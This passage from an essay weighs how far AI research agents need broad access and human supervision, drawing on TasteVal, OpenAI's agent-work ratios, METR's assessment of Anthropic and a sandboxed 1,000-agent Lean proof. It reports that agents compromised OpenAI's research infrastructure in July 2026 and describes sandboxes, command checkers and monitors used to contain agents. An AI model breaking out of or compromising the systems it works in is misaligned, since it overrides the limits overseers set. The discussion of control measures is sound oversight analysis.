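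An agent that could accurately predict experimental results would have less need to see them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed only about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation would allow, even though the models could see the scores of earlier experiments in the same run.

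TasteVal is therefore good evidence that an agent can choose experiments without controlling the machines that run them, but it doesn't support withholding the results from the agent. In a company, those results are often the kind of secrets that Anthropic would not let METR publish. TasteVal's automatic monitors also passed reports on quickly, whereas having a person check each one could slow the work as much as output checks slow research on health records.

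Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task also took 30 hours of human work to design and build. At $100 an hour, the rate in the earlier payments example, that work would come to $3,000, more than ten times the cost of an Opus 5.5 run. An ordinary research question needs less preparation than a benchmark task, but it rarely comes with a quick and reliable score.

Choosing which problems deserve attention is a separate skill, and TasteVal doesn't measure it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and the test had only 92 pairs, so Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. For now, people would probably have to make many of these choices whatever access the agent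 had.

### How much human help research agents still need

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That leaves about 2.6 hours of human work of all kinds per agent day, so supervision must take less than that on average. This ratio doesn't measure how useful the agents' work was.

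Over six months, humans stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

These agents clearly have access to some internal systems. Colleagues told OpenAI's measurement team that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. An agent with only a brief and a few files could not have replaced much of that help, because it would not have seen what had gone wrong.

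Anthropic's figures also suggest that people remain closely involved. By the company's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR's outside assessment drew on staff interviews and internal data supplied over about 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup.

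Most of that help was AI assisting researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without researchers. The first reply to Shlegeris is therefore only partly right about bottlenecks. Restricting agents' access would give people more to do, but people would still be a bottleneck even if every agent had an employee's permissions.

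### When OpenAI tightened access

OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that supplied isolated computing environments for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, so the fall does not measure the effect of the restrictions alone.

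In a second change in August, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

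Research may have lost a good deal from the restriction even though total use of the computers hardly changed. Researchers presumably preferred the Astra experiments to the ones that replaced them, since they were not already running the replacements. The loss is the difference in value between the two sets of experiments, plus the time spent moving the work, and OpenAI measured neither. The harm avoided is also uncertain, but the July discovery is a reason to take it seriously.

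### A thousand agents without internet access

Anthropic has shown that agents can get far in closed sandboxes when a computer can check their work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them.

One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. Each agent had its own sandbox with Lean, a command line and a file editor, but no internet. A gateway outside the sandboxes carried requests to the Claude model, a shared code repository and a shared database. The agents worked on their own branches and submitted proofs to the main version, where a grader checked them. Another program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions.

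The agents could therefore share work without gaining access to Anthropic's wider systems, using the database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. This mattered because agents in Anthropic's early attempts at the theorem had lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. An employee's access to company records would not have solved that coordination problem.

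Anthropic's first proof of the theorem, published in September, took dozens of agents 11 days. They had direction from a researcher and used a platform built for formal mathematics. The team's new proof was one-seventh as long, and the agents used a third as many output tokens to write it.

But insiders had already done much of the preparation. They supplied 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 smaller results from the first proof. Zhang and colleagues call the run a toy experiment. Most AI research also has no equivalent of Lean. If 1,000 agents each reported a better way to train a model, the company would need computing time to repeat their experiments and people to decide which results to trust.
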